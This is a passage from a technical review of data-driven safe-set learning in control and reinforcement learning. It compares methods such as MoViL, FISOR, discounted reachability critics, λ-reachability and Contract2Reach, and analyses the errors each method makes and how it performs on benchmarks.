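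One recording of a driver who braked and then stayed parked would protect state 2 for as long as the recording lasts. But in a continuous system it would protect only the exact position and speed recorded, and nearby states would still depend on the network. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would also keep state 2, if the network underestimated that state's probability by no more than 0.01. Doomed states would then be certain to be removed only if the network overestimated their probabilities by less than 0.04.

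If no driver ever braked at state 2, the recordings contain no evidence that the brakes work there. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) surveys guarantees for learning from data and describes coverage, meaning how well the data represent the states that the desired policy would visit, as the binding constraint offline, because the recorded behaviour determines it. Without such coverage, reliable improvement is impossible unless the learner makes further assumptions. The learned set can therefore omit states in the kernel even with unlimited recordings from the same drivers.

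### When outcomes are random

A positive label can also come from luck. Suppose a state has only one action, which leads to the parking place half the time and into the wall otherwise. The state is outside the kernel, because Pre requires an action that leads into the set with probability one. But about half of its labels are positive in every round, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so MoViL never removes it. Step 5 no longer works as a proof either, since a single lucky recording would prevent the state's removal.

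*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) describes the same problem for rewards, where a high value may reflect a "lucky" sample instead of a good action. To avoid this, the method averages over the outcomes of each action before favouring the best actions.

MoViL distinguishes between actions only after the last round. It then trains two networks to predict whether a given action in a given state leads into the learned set, and uses the lower of their two scores. In the benchmark tests, an action passes if this score is at least 0.99. This screens out actions that usually fail, but the labels still come from the learned set, so if that set contains a doomed state, an action that leads there can get a high score.

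Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deal with random outcomes by counting. For each action in each state, they estimate the probability of every possible next state and put an interval around it of

± √(log(2/δ) / 2N),

where N is the number of times the action appears in the data and δ is the permitted chance that this interval is wrong. In a system with 800 possible transitions, 90% confidence in all the intervals at once requires δ = 0.1/800. The margin is then about 0.22 after 100 recorded uses of an action, and about 0.07 after 1,000.

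Their shield permits an action only if, under the worst probabilities within these intervals, the chance of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state is above 1 − θ. With the chosen confidence, every permitted action also meets this limit in the real system. The method requires knowing in advance which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. It also doesn't account for risks already taken, so a limit of θ = 0.2, which three of the four benchmarks use, does not cap the risk of a whole run at 20%. On a frozen-lake task with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal.

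### The Dubins-car test

Wang and Zhang tested MoViL's accuracy on a Dubins car, a model of a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its state is two position coordinates and a heading. The car has speed 1 and a smallest turning radius of 1, and it must avoid a round obstacle of radius 0.8. The controller picks a new steering action every 0.1 seconds.

The data consisted of 200,000 transitions in trajectories of at most 64 steps. Some trajectories started near the obstacle and others anywhere in the area. The recorded steering was either uniformly random or as hard as possible to one side. This mix suits the recovery theorem well because only hard steering can save the car near the edge of the doomed set, and uniformly random steering alone would rarely include it.

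For comparison, Wang and Zhang computed the safe set numerically on a grid of 91 × 91 × 40 points. They checked each method at 60,000 states, half drawn from a ring around the obstacle. The table gives averages over three random seeds. Overlap is the number of states classified as safe by both the method and the grid computation, divided by the number classified as safe by at least one of them.

| Method | Overlap | Doomed states called safe | Safe states called doomed | Training time |
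|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| Fitted value iteration | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

MoViL and FISOR learned from the same recordings. FISOR, which discounts the future, made no permissive errors in this test but rejected about nine times as many safe states as MoViL. Someone who needs a filter for a dangerous machine could reasonably prefer FISOR, even though its result has the lowest overlap.

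Overlap is also a poor measure of danger here. The figures in the table imply that only about a tenth of the test states were doomed. A method that called every state safe would therefore have an overlap of about 90%.

Fitted value iteration, which trains a network on a discounted equation, comes from *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026). It computes its training targets by simulating the controls in a known model of the car, so gaps in the recordings do not affect it. MoViL came close to its accuracy without a model, which is a strong result. The difference in training time is harder to interpret, because Wang and Zhang kept the original training schedule of fitted value iteration and did not report how soon it reached a similar accuracy. El-Hajj and colleagues leave open whether their method converges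 when a neural network replaces the exact function.

MoViL stopped after 20 rounds with one seed and after 23 with the other two, but its accuracy levelled off at about round 10 because of the geometry of the problem. A car heading straight for the obstacle becomes doomed about 0.7 units from its edge, and even if it steers as hard as it can, it delays the crash by just under one second, or about ten control steps. A system in which doomed states can survive for thousands of steps would need far more rounds, each with its own chance of a wrong removal, so this test provides little evidence about such systems.

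The learned set is an estimate of the safe set and does not prove safety. The 0.42% in the table reflects states in the learned set from which, according to the grid, the car cannot avoid the obstacle. Some of these disagreements may come from errors in the grid, which is also an approximation, but the method does not identify the states where the network is wrong. The rate also varied considerably between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points. FISOR's rate of 0.00% does not prove safety either, because it covers only the states tested.

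### Seventeen benchmark tasks

Wang and Zhang then ran MoViL on 17 tasks from DSRL, a standard benchmark for offline safe learning. Eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, where simulated robots run along a corridor or around a circle, and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive. Here MoViL supplies only the safety check. A separate policy imitates the recorded trajectories that had high reward and low cost. If the policy's proposed action fails the check, the system considers ten candidate actions, including the original, and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, even if that action also fails the check.

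*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which introduced DSRL, measures safety by normalised cost, the total cost of an episode divided by the maximum allowed. A method passes a task if its average normalised cost is at most 1. The table compares MoViL with FISOR and two recent methods, GSCO and LSPC, which keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

| Method | Bullet reward | Bullet cost | MetaDrive reward | MetaDrive cost | Tasks over the limit |
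|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0 |
| GSCO | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0 |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 1 |
| LSPC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 8 |

On both groups of tasks, MoViL had the lowest average cost of the seven methods compared. Other methods that stayed within the cost limit sometimes earned more reward. On a task in which a drone flies in a circle, FISOR scored 0.60 with no recorded cost, while MoViL scored 0.47. LSPC stayed within the limit and earned more than MoViL on all three of MetaDrive's medium-road tasks, but its cost there was at least twelve times MoViL's.

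Passing the benchmark is much easier than never failing, because the limit was a total cost of 10 per episode. MoViL's highest normalised cost, 0.11 on a car-circling task, therefore corresponds to an average cost of about 1.1 per episode. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, point out that a limit on expected total cost does not address violations at individual states. Their method, FOCAL, also met the cost limits on every DSRL task they tested. The scores measure the whole system, including the imitating policy and the fallback, so only the car test directly measures MoViL's learned set.

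Wang and Zhang also tested the system with parts removed on the eight Bullet tasks. The imitating policy alone earned the most reward, but its cost came close to the limit. Always choosing the action with the lowest predicted cost gave much less reward than the full system, and a higher cost. Removing calibration raised cost and left reward about the same. Removing the protection of recorded safe states raised cost further and reduced reward.

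Protection only prevents the removal of safe states, so the rise in cost without it is surprising. Cost probably rises because a smaller safe set rejects more of the imitating policy's actions, so the fallback, which is less safe than the full system, acts more often.

The effect of the threshold p_min depended on the task. When Wang and Zhang raised it from 0.005 to 0.2 on the drone-circling task, cost and reward both fell substantially. At 0.3, reward fell further but cost rose again. On the car-circling task, reward held steady up to 0.1 and then declined with little reduction in cost. Results on a MetaDrive task hardly changed at any setting. This fits the recovery theorem, in which a low threshold admits states that the network overestimates and a high one removes safe states with little support.

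On three tasks, training the safety networks on 25% of the data gave results similar to training on all of it. This suggests that the amount of data did not limit the results. The comparison does not test coverage, because a quarter of the recordings may still include the same regions and kinds of action.

### Assumptions that turn recordings into a proof

A proof must bound what happens between the recorded states. *Synthesizing provably invariant sets via stochastically sampled data* (Strong, Kashani and colleagues, 2025) does this with a known Lipschitz constant L. If two states are a distance r apart, their next states are at most Lr apart. The method applies to systems without a control input, such as a machine whose controller is already fixed.

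The method divides the allowed region into boxes and matches each box to the nearest recorded state. If all points in the box are within r of that state, they must all land within Lr of the recorded next state. The method keeps the box if the whole region within Lr of that next state lies inside the current set, and otherwise removes or splits it, as in the box-based shrinking methods described earlier. Once no more boxes are removed or split, the remaining boxes form an invariant set, provided L is correct.

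With sparse data, the landing zones are large and the proven set can be empty. In one example with two state variables and an allowed region of area 4, the largest set proved from 10,000 random samples had an area of 3.286. An earlier version, which chose its own sampling points, proved a set of area 3.467 from 2,178 samples. Proving a set from recordings made for another purpose is therefore less efficient than proving it from well-placed trials.

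The number of samples needed also grows quickly with the number of state variables. If the smallest box radius is 0.01, the worst-case bound for well-placed samples is 10,000 per unit of area with two variables and a trillion per unit of volume with six.

*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) uses a Lipschitz constant in a similar way within Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, and its sets are guaranteed to lie inside the true safe set. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) does not need this constant and recovered more of the true set in its examples. But it assumes that the dynamics follow a Gaussian process, and under that assumption its sets lie inside the true ones only with a chosen probability.

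## Discounting the future to make the answer unique

Many safety critics, including FISOR, avoid choosing between a least and a greatest fixed point by multiplying the value of the next state by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, which gives the equation a single solution. But that solution may not describe the viability kernel, and how it differs from the kernel determines which mistakes the critic makes.

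### One fixed point from any start

A contraction, such as the discounted update in ordinary reinforcement learning, reduces the largest gap between any two value functions to at most c times its old size, for some fixed c below 1. It has at most one fixed point, because applying it to two fixed points would leave the gap between them unchanged, which is possible only if the gap is zero.

Applying the map repeatedly also leads to the fixed point from any start. Each step is at most c times as long as the one before, so the total length of the steps is finite and the sequence converges. Stefan Banach proved this in 1922 for any complete space, one with no missing limit points. The bounded functions on a set of states form such a space. The discounted operators below are also monotone, so by Tarski's theorem they still have a least and a greatest fixed point, but the two are now the same function.

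Discounting cannot work directly on sets. A set of states corresponds to a function with only the values 0 and 1, so the gap between two different sets is always exactly 1. A contraction would have to shrink that gap to below 1, and the only smaller gap possible between sets is 0, so it would map every set to the same set. Discounting therefore needs graded values, from which the engineer recovers a safe set by applying a cutoff, usually zero. The exact discounted value can be unique and still fall on the wrong side of that cutoff.

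### The 2019 equation on a corridor

Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced the standard discounted safety equation in 2019. Let g(s) be a safety margin that is positive in allowed states and negative in failures, such as the distance to the nearest wall. The equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{g(s), max V(s′)},

where the maximum runs over the states s′ that the available actions lead to. With γ = 1 it becomes V(s) = min{g(s), max V(s′)}, whose intended solution is the smallest margin the system will ever have under the best control. Taking a minimum or maximum never widens a gap, and γ multiplies the only term that contains V, so the discounted operator is a contraction with factor γ.

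The term (1 − γ) g(s) gives the states in a loop a unique value. In the eight-state example, let g be +1 in allowed states and −1 at the wall. The parked state 1 leads only to itself, so without a discount its equation is V = min{1, V}, which holds for any V up to 1. With a discount the equation becomes V = (1 − γ) + γV, whose only solution is V = 1. States 4 and 5, which lead to each other, also get the value 1.

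Doomed states can come out wrong. Consider a corridor in which each state has one action, leading one step closer to a wall. The wall has value −1, and a state n steps away has value (1 − γ) + γ times the value of the next state, which works out as

V = 1 − 2γⁿ.

This value is positive once γⁿ drops below one half. At γ = 0.9, it is −0.06 six steps from the wall and +0.04 seven steps away, so the critic rates every state seven or more steps away as safe, although none of them can avoid the wall. At γ = 0.99, the first error occurs 69 steps from the wall. States 6 and 7 of the eight-state example are close enough to the wall for their values to have the correct sign at γ = 0.9, but γ = 0.7 would give state 6 a value of +0.02.

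Researchers often read γ as the probability that an episode continues after each step. Then γⁿ is the probability that the episode lasts long enough for the car to hit the wall, and V is the average over episodes, counting +1 for each that ends before the crash and −1 for each that doesn't. The critic therefore rates a doomed state as safe when more than half of the imagined episodes end before the crash.

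Any errors in the exact solution are permissive, because the set of states with V ≥ 0 contains the whole kernel. Suppose V is at least zero throughout the kernel before an update. Every kernel state has a positive margin and an action that leads to another kernel state, so both terms of the equation are at least zero there, and so is the updated V. Iterating from V = 0 therefore keeps every kernel value at zero or above, and the iteration converges to the equation's only solution.

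The set is therefore a valid starting point for shrinking. The first pass removes the seventh state, which fails the one-step check because its only action leads to the sixth, outside the set. The next pass removes the eighth state, and so on. In a corridor of 1,000 states at γ = 0.9, starting from the discounted solution takes 994 removals instead of 1,000, which saves very little work.

The margin sizes matter as well as γ. If allowed states have margin a and failures have margin −b, the value in the corridor is a − (a + b)γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, an allowed margin of 10 and a failure margin of −1 reduce the distance to the first error from 69 steps to 10. An allowed margin of 1 and a failure margin of −10 increase it to 239. An engineer who measures clearance in metres and records a collision as a slight overlap is unintentionally close to the first case.

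### Higher thresholds and larger discount factors

One repair is to accept a state only if V is at least a threshold η > 0. In the corridor with margins of ±1 and γ = 0.99, η = 0.9 moves the first error from 69 steps from the wall to 299, and η = 0.99 moves it to 528. No threshold below 1 removes the error entirely, because the value of a doomed state approaches 1 as its distance from the wall grows.

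The threshold also rejects safe states with small margins. If g is the distance to the wall in metres, a car parked half a metre away has a value of 0.5 forever, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes it. This is one way a threshold can restrict a controller, as it did in the pendulum experiment.

The other repair is to move γ towards 1. The table shows the effect in the corridor with margins of ±1, along with two drawbacks.

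| γ | First doomed state rated safe | Updates needed to cut the initial error 100-fold | Largest lasting error if each update is off by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps from the wall | 44 | 10ε |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 459 | 100ε |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 4,603 | 1,000ε |

The last column follows from the contraction. Each update multiplies the old error by at most γ and adds at most ε, so the error can build up to ε/(1 − γ). A neural network makes some error at every update, so raising γ to reduce the known bias from discounting can introduce a larger bias of unknown size.

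A larger γ also slows recovery from a bad initialization. If every value starts at −1, the parked state has value 1 − 2γᵏ after k updates. This value turns positive after seven updates at γ = 0.9 and after 693 at γ = 0.999. When γ is just below 1, the spurious solution in which nothing is safe is no longer a fixed point, but the iteration takes a long time to leave it.

Engineers often raise γ during training to get quick early progress and a more accurate final answer. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 when training its baseline. The remaining bias still depends on the final value. At γ = 0.99, the discount weight halves in about 69 steps, which take about 1.4 seconds at 50 control steps per second, the rate of the humanoid robot in the paper's hardware tests.

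### Why FISOR can err on the conservative side

FISOR uses the 2019 equation with the sign reversed, so that positive values mean danger. Its margin h(s) is positive in a failure, and it trains the value Q(s,a) of a recorded action towards

(1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)}.

To approximate the lowest Q among the recorded actions at s′, Zheng and colleagues train a separate network for V using reversed expectile regression. This method minimizes a squared error that gives weight τ to actions whose Q lies below V and weight 1 − τ to those whose Q lies above V. Setting τ between 0.5 and 1 pulls V below the average Q, towards the lowest recorded Q.

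For any τ below 1, V stays above the lowest recorded Q unless all the recorded actions have the same value. Suppose a fraction p of the actions recorded in a state are safe, with Q = −1, and the rest are unsafe, with Q = +1. Minimising the lopsided error gives a positive V, which means "unsafe", exactly when p is less than 1 − τ. With τ = 0.9, the method would label a state unsafe if fewer than 10% of the recorded drivers braked there, even though braking works every time. The update then passes this conservative error back to earlier states.

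*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) uses the same update for swerving on slippery roads. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues train on recordings of a real vehicle driven at its handling limits, and note that V approaches the lowest recorded value only as τ approaches 1. Their margin combines two dangers, collision and loss of stability, through a smooth approximation of the maximum. This approximation exceeds the true maximum by up to (ln 2)/κ, where κ is the smoothing parameter, which makes the margin slightly more cautious.

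A trained critic can therefore have both a permissive bias from the discount and a conservative bias from the data. In the Dubins-car comparison, all of FISOR's errors were conservative, probably because the bias from the data dominated. Cars that cannot avoid a crash in that task crash too soon for a mild discount to make their states look safe.

### Keeping the sign correct

El-Hajj and colleagues apply the discount differently. Their value function, which earlier control research had introduced, shrinks a margin according to how far in the future it occurs, and then takes the smallest shrunken margin. In discrete steps, and for the problem of avoiding failure, the equation is

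V(s) = min{g(s), γ max V(s′)}.

Multiplying a margin by a positive number cannot change its sign, so the margin of a future failure stays negative however distant the failure is. The operator is still a contraction with factor γ. In the corridor, the value n steps from the wall is −γⁿ. The parked state satisfies V = min{1, γV}, whose only solution is V = 0. Every permanently safe state in the example has value 0.

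The cutoff is now correct, but safe states lie exactly on it and distant doomed states lie just below it. A network with errors of up to 0.01 cannot reliably distinguish them when failure is more than 44 steps away at γ = 0.9, or more than 459 at γ = 0.99. Its errors can go either way, whereas the exact solution of the 2019 equation errs only by being too permissive. Zheng and colleagues had encountered a similar problem with critics that add up future violations, because a safe state's total should be exactly zero, which a network rarely outputs. A small negative cutoff would keep more safe states but also admit the most distant doomed ones.

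The starting point also matters with the sign-preserving equation. If every value starts at −1, the parked state has the value −γᵏ after k updates. This converges to 0, as Banach's theorem implies, but it is negative after every finite number of updates, so a cutoff at zero always labels the parked car unsafe. Under the 2019 equation, the value of the same state eventually becomes positive. An exact iteration of the sign-preserving equation should therefore start from g or from another function that is nonnegative at every safe state.

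The sign can also fail if no best action exists. The state s from the first section leads to corridors of every finite length, so its doomed successors have values arbitrarily close to zero. Their least upper bound is zero, so V(s) = 0 although failure is certain. El-Hajj and colleagues assume a closed and bounded set of controls, which excludes this example.

They tested the method with neural networks on two small problems. The first was a double integrator, a point mass that the controller pushes along a line toward a target. It can reach the target from every state, so that test has no boundary to get wrong. The second was a Dubins car avoiding an obstacle, where they compared the learned boundary with a numerical solution of the undiscounted problem over a long horizon. The two boundaries nearly matched in the plots. The paper gives no error rates, but Wang and Zhang also tested this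 method, as fitted value iteration, on a Dubins car, and it made few errors of either kind.

The car is an easy case for this kind of discount. Training uses a discount rate of 1 per second and an update interval of 0.1 seconds, which give γ of about 0.905, although the paper's parameter list has 0.9512. A car that can't avoid the obstacle hits it within about a second, so the discount shrinks its value by less than a factor of three. A system that can drift for a minute before an unavoidable failure would be a much harder test because, at the same discount rate, the margin would nearly vanish.

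### Looking further ahead before relying on the critic

The 2019 equation bootstraps after every step, so each update passes information about a crash back only one step. λ-reachability can pass it back further. For each recorded state, Chen and colleagues' method draws a random number of steps n, continuing after each step with probability λ. It takes the worst margin over those n recorded steps and, with probability δⁿ, also takes into account the critic's value for the final state. The average n is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99.

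With λ = 0 the method always looks one step ahead, and its equation is exactly the 2019 equation for a fixed policy, with δ in place of γ. For other values, the contraction factor is the average of δⁿ,

(1 − λ)δ / (1 − λδ).

With λ and δ both at 0.99, the contraction factor is about 0.50, so each exact update halves the error, whereas a one-step update at γ = 0.99 removes only 1% of it. Solving the equation for the corridor puts the first permissive error at 167 steps instead of 69. Raising λ to 0.999 while keeping δ at 0.99 moves the first error to about 800 steps and reduces the contraction factor to 0.09. A higher λ improves both accuracy and speed because the method relies less on its own predictions.

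In exchange, the method needs long unbroken recordings, and the experiments cap n at 200 steps. The recorded steps also come from one policy, so they can't be used to tell what a better policy could have done after the first step. The method therefore estimates the safe set of that policy, not the viability kernel. Chen and colleagues prove that the exact solution never overstates the danger to the policy and approaches the true value as λ approaches 1. For λ below 1, its errors are therefore again permissive.

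They tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, with a walking policy they had already trained. The critic predicted whether the robot would lose its balance or, in one task, be hit by a ball. The table gives the permissive error rate, which is how often the critic rated a state safe when that state led to a later failure.

| Test | λ-reachability | One-step discounted critic |
|---|---|---|
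| Simulation, flat ground | 0.21% | 49.31% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 6.49% | 59.68% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 6.12% | 60.47% |
| Real robot, pushed on flat ground | 20.31% | 45.21% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 30.54% | 72.20% |

In simulation on flat ground, λ-reachability also gave 99.98% of the longest possible warning time before a failure, against 22.05% for the one-step critic.

Slow learning probably explains more of the gap in simulation than the bias of the discounted equation does. The networks started with values that marked every state as strongly safe, because Chen and colleagues found that pessimistic starting values can reinforce themselves. Training lasted 2,000 steps, and the copy of the network that supplied the labels changed every tenth step, moving 5% of the way towards the current network each time. This left little time for information about a fall to spread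 back to earlier states, one step at a time. λ-reachability with λ = 0 did almost as badly as the baseline, with a permissive error rate of 47.42% on flat ground.

The comparison on the real robot is harder to interpret because λ-reachability trained two networks instead of one and had extra loss terms, including one that directly rewards the correct sign. With λ = 0, its error rate on flat ground was 31.80%, compared with 45.21% for the baseline, although the two equations are nearly the same, so the extra terms probably account for part of the advantage. The lowest error rate in that test, 18.77%, came from λ = 0.5, which looks ahead two steps on average. Chen and colleagues suggest that noisy sensors made long predictions from simulation less reliable.

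### A contraction without a discount

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, obtain a contraction from the way they divide up time. They solve a problem with a fixed end time T, in which a state is safe if the controller can avoid failure until T. They work backwards from T in slices of length Δt. Within each slice, the value satisfies

V(x,t) = min{g(x), (1 − β) V(x, t + Δt) + β max V(x′, t)},

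where x′ is the state after a short move of duration Δs, and β = Δt/(Δt + Δs). The value at t + Δt is already known from the previous slice, so the unknown function appears only behind the factor β. Each slice is therefore a contraction with a single solution. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact solutions converge to the true undiscounted value as both Δt and Δs shrink to zero.

The choice of fixed point matters again when T is large. Once a further slice changes nothing, V(x, t + Δt) equals V(x,t), and the equation reduces to the undiscounted one, V = min{g, max V(x′)}, which has more than one solution. The end condition V(x,T) = g(x) selects the greatest. No solution can exceed g, and each slice preserves the order of functions, so the values decrease from g towards the greatest solution. If the end condition were −1 everywhere, every slice would return −1 and no state would be classed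 as safe. Contract2Reach is thus a form of shrinking from K in which each pass solves a problem with a unique solution.

It also has the error of stopping early. In the corridor with Δt = Δs and one step per move, exactly the states fewer than k steps from the wall have negative values after k slices. All other states look safe, which is correct for a guarantee that ends at T but not for one without an end. A smaller Δs also brings back the problem of weak contraction, since β is 0.9 when Δs is a ninth of Δt and approaches 1 as Δs shrinks further.

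The learned version trains a separate set of network weights for each slice. It also simulates its own controller for several slices and uses the lower of the simulated value and the value from the equation. A state counts as safe only if it is safe under both estimates, which makes permissive errors less likely.

Lee and colleagues compared it with three methods that train a network to satisfy the undiscounted differential equation directly. They judged each safe set by simulating the method's own controller from a million starting states. The table includes only the strongest of the three, MPC-DeepReach, and shows each method at its best learning rate. Overlap is the measure used for the Dubins car, and the error rate is how often the controller failed when it started from a state rated safe.

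| System | Contract2Reach overlap | Contract2Reach error rate | MPC-DeepReach overlap | MPC-DeepReach error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 0.996 | 0.06% | 0.974 | 1.41% |
| Quadrotor, 13 state variables | 0.993 | 0.24% | 0.998 | 0.14% |
| Publisher–subscriber system, 40 state variables | 0.963 | 3.04% | 0.983 | 0.25% |

Contract2Reach was clearly better than MPC-DeepReach on the drone, but on the largest system its error rate was twelve times as high. Even so, it got the shape of that system's boundary right more often. Across 100 two-dimensional cross-sections, Contract2Reach drew the wrong number of boundary curves in 27%, compared with 72% for MPC-DeepReach, which drew no boundary at all in 9%. These mistakes hardly affect the overlap because the cross-sections occupy so little of the 40-dimensional space.

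The original DeepReach, another of the three comparison methods, rated nearly every state of the drone safe, and its controller failed from 81% of them. It was too permissive, which is the opposite of the collapsed critic's error. None of the three methods uses a discount, so the experiment does not show whether Contract2Reach does better than a well-tuned discounted critic.

### Learning the task and the safety value together

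The critics above estimate safety and leave the task to another part of the system. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two in one value. Leaving out disturbances and random outcomes, their equation for an action a in state s with reward r is

Q(s,a) = (1 − γ) min{r, g(s)} + γ min{r + max Q(s′,a′), Y(s,a)}.

Here Y is the safety value from the 2019 equation, computed for the current policy, which picks the action with the highest Q. Y acts as a cap, so an action that could earn a large reward still gets a low Q if the current policy would later come close to failure.

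Because Y is specific to the current policy, the states it marks as safe in the limit as γ approaches 1 form a subset of the kernel, which may omit some safe states. In one version of the eight-state example, the car at state 2 can either brake and enter 1 or fail to brake and enter 6. If the current policy fails to brake, its safe set omits state 2, although the kernel includes it. The policy can still improve because Y scores each action as if the policy took over only afterwards, so braking at 2, which leads to the parked state, scores 1. With a fixed γ below 1, Y also has the permissive error shown in the corridor example, so the marked set can include states that are doomed under any policy.

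The equation for Q is a contraction when Y is fixed, and the equation for Y is a contraction when Q is fixed and no actions are tied. The combined system is not guaranteed to be a contraction, because a tiny change in Q can switch the chosen action and make Y jump. Rao and colleagues therefore update Y quickly and Q slowly, so that Y has nearly settled before the policy changes much.

For finite systems, they prove that Q converges to values whose policy earns the highest return possible without leaving the kernel. Among other conditions, the values of Q must come close enough to ones whose policy is already safe, so where the learning leads can still depend on where it starts. They must also multiply the safety margins by a large factor K, so that the cap does not hold back safe actions. A sufficient value is

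K = (2 − γ) R / ((1 − γ) m),

where R is the largest reward and m is the smallest safety value that any of the safe policies considered has in the kernel, before scaling. With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and m = 0.1, K is 1,010. Factors of this size can make training numerically unstable, so in practice Rao and colleagues tune K by hand to be as high as they can manage.

They tested a neural version, JointSAC, on 11 simulated control tasks with an adversary that pushed the robot towards failure. The average safety cost per episode, over five training seeds and 300 test runs per seed, was at most 0.03 on every task and rounded to zero on seven. A separately learned safety filter had costs of up to 0.35. JointSAC also earned more reward than the filter on ten of the tasks, for example 3,267 against 1,170 on a hopping robot. These results do not contradict the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which assumes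 a perfect filter.

Three methods that limit the average cost were less consistent. One of them, PPO-Lag, earned more than JointSAC on a running task (2,214 against 1,783) but had an average cost of 153. The convergence proof does not cover any of these runs, because with neural networks a safe policy is no longer guaranteed to stay safe during learning.

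## Systems with chance: when the correct answer is trivial and when iteration stops at the wrong one

In many systems with random outcomes, the safety equation has a single solution even without a discount, but that solution is zero for every state.

With random outcomes, many states are neither safe nor doomed. If a car's brakes work nine times out of ten, the viability kernel excludes the state where the car has to brake, because no action there leads to safety with probability one. Engineers therefore often replace the set with a probability. Suppose a fixed policy controls the system, and let q(x) be the probability that the system stays in the allowed set K forever when it starts at x. If x is a failure, q(x) = 0. If x is allowed,

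q(x) = the average of q over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes*, note that q = 0 everywhere is always a solution to this equation, just as the empty set is for the safe-set equation. The correct solution is the largest one that never exceeds 1. Iteration approaches it from above, starting with 1 at every allowed state and 0 at every failure state. After n rounds, each value is the probability of avoiding failure for n steps. The states whose value is exactly 1 are those that n rounds of shrinking from K would keep.

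### A small risk at every step

Suppose every allowed state has a 0.1% chance of failure per step. The probability of surviving n steps is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000. The probability q of surviving forever satisfies q = 0.999q, whose only solution is zero. The greatest fixed point is therefore correct, but it can't help an engineer choose between controllers, because a controller with a 10% risk per step also scores zero.

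Where a risk occurs matters more than its size. In the eight-state example, suppose the brakes at state 2 fail 10% of the time and the car then enters state 6. The survival probability at state 2 is 90%, because the car takes the risk once and then stays parked. Now suppose the brakes always work, but another vehicle has a 0.1% chance of hitting the parked car at every step. The survival probability is then zero at both states 1 and 2.

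### Absorbing sets

A set is absorbing if the system, once inside, stays there with probability one. The parked state forms an absorbing set in the first version of the example but not in the second. Tkachev and Abate assume that K is compact and that the distribution of the next state varies continuously with the current state. They prove that three statements are then equivalent:

- K contains no absorbing set except the empty one;
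- the survival probability is zero everywhere;
- the equation has only one solution.

The equation is linear, so if q solves it, so does every multiple of q. If the survival probability is positive anywhere, the equation therefore has infinitely many solutions. If K contains no absorbing set, there are an integer m and a number ρ below 1 such that the system survives m steps with probability at most ρ from any start. It then survives nm steps with probability at most ρⁿ, which falls to zero as n grows.

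Linearity also implies that the supremum of the survival probability q over K is either 0 or 1. If it were 0.7, for example, dividing q by 0.7 would give a larger solution that still never exceeds 1, but q is already the largest such solution.

Compactness is essential here. Consider a walker on the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … who steps up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3, and fails if they step below 0. From position n, the walker survives forever with probability 1 − (1/2)ⁿ⁺¹. But there is no absorbing set, because a long enough run of downward steps leads to failure from any position. The walker survives by drifting upwards without limit, which is impossible in a compact set.

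*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) connects these probabilities with control invariance. It covers systems in which a known function f gives the next state from the current state and a random disturbance. Wu, Ong and Xue show in a lemma that some state in a compact set of allowed states has a positive probability of staying allowed forever if and only if the set contains a nonempty subset where the system, once inside, stays forever with probability one.

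This equivalence also follows from Tkachev and Abate's theorem, but Wu and colleagues strengthen it. They prove that there is then also a robust invariant set, which no disturbance, however unlikely, can make the system leave. They assume that the system has no control input, that f is continuous, and that the disturbances are drawn independently from one distribution on a compact set, where every neighbourhood has positive probability. If one disturbance could push the system out of a closed set, then by continuity so could all disturbances close to it, and together these have positive probability.

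Whether the survival probability is zero everywhere therefore depends on which disturbances are possible, not on how likely they are. Suppose the next state is 0.5x + d and the allowed states run from −1 to 1. If d never exceeds 0.5 in size, the whole interval is invariant and the survival probability is 1. If d follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, the survival probability is zero, because a large enough disturbance eventually occurs. Yet the risk per step is below one in three million, so experiments can hardly distinguish the two models.

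Tkachev and Abate show that this sensitivity is general. They modify a model by adding a probability δ of jumping to a random point that may lie outside K. However small δ is, the survival probability falls to zero everywhere, including at states where it was 1. A model fitted only to measurements always has some error, so measurements alone can't establish whether long-run survival is possible. Establishing this requires structural knowledge, such as a physical limit on the disturbance.

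### Finite missions and accepted risks

One alternative is to compute the probability of surviving a fixed number of steps. The iteration from above computes this in each round, so there is no fixed point to choose. For a 1,000-step mission, controllers with per-step risks of 0.1% and 0.01% have a 37% and 90% chance of surviving. This probability gives no guarantee after the last step. It also depends on the number of steps left, so the best action may change as the mission nears its end. Tkachev and Abate note that the guaranteed error bound grows in proportion to the number of steps for methods that divide the state space into cells.

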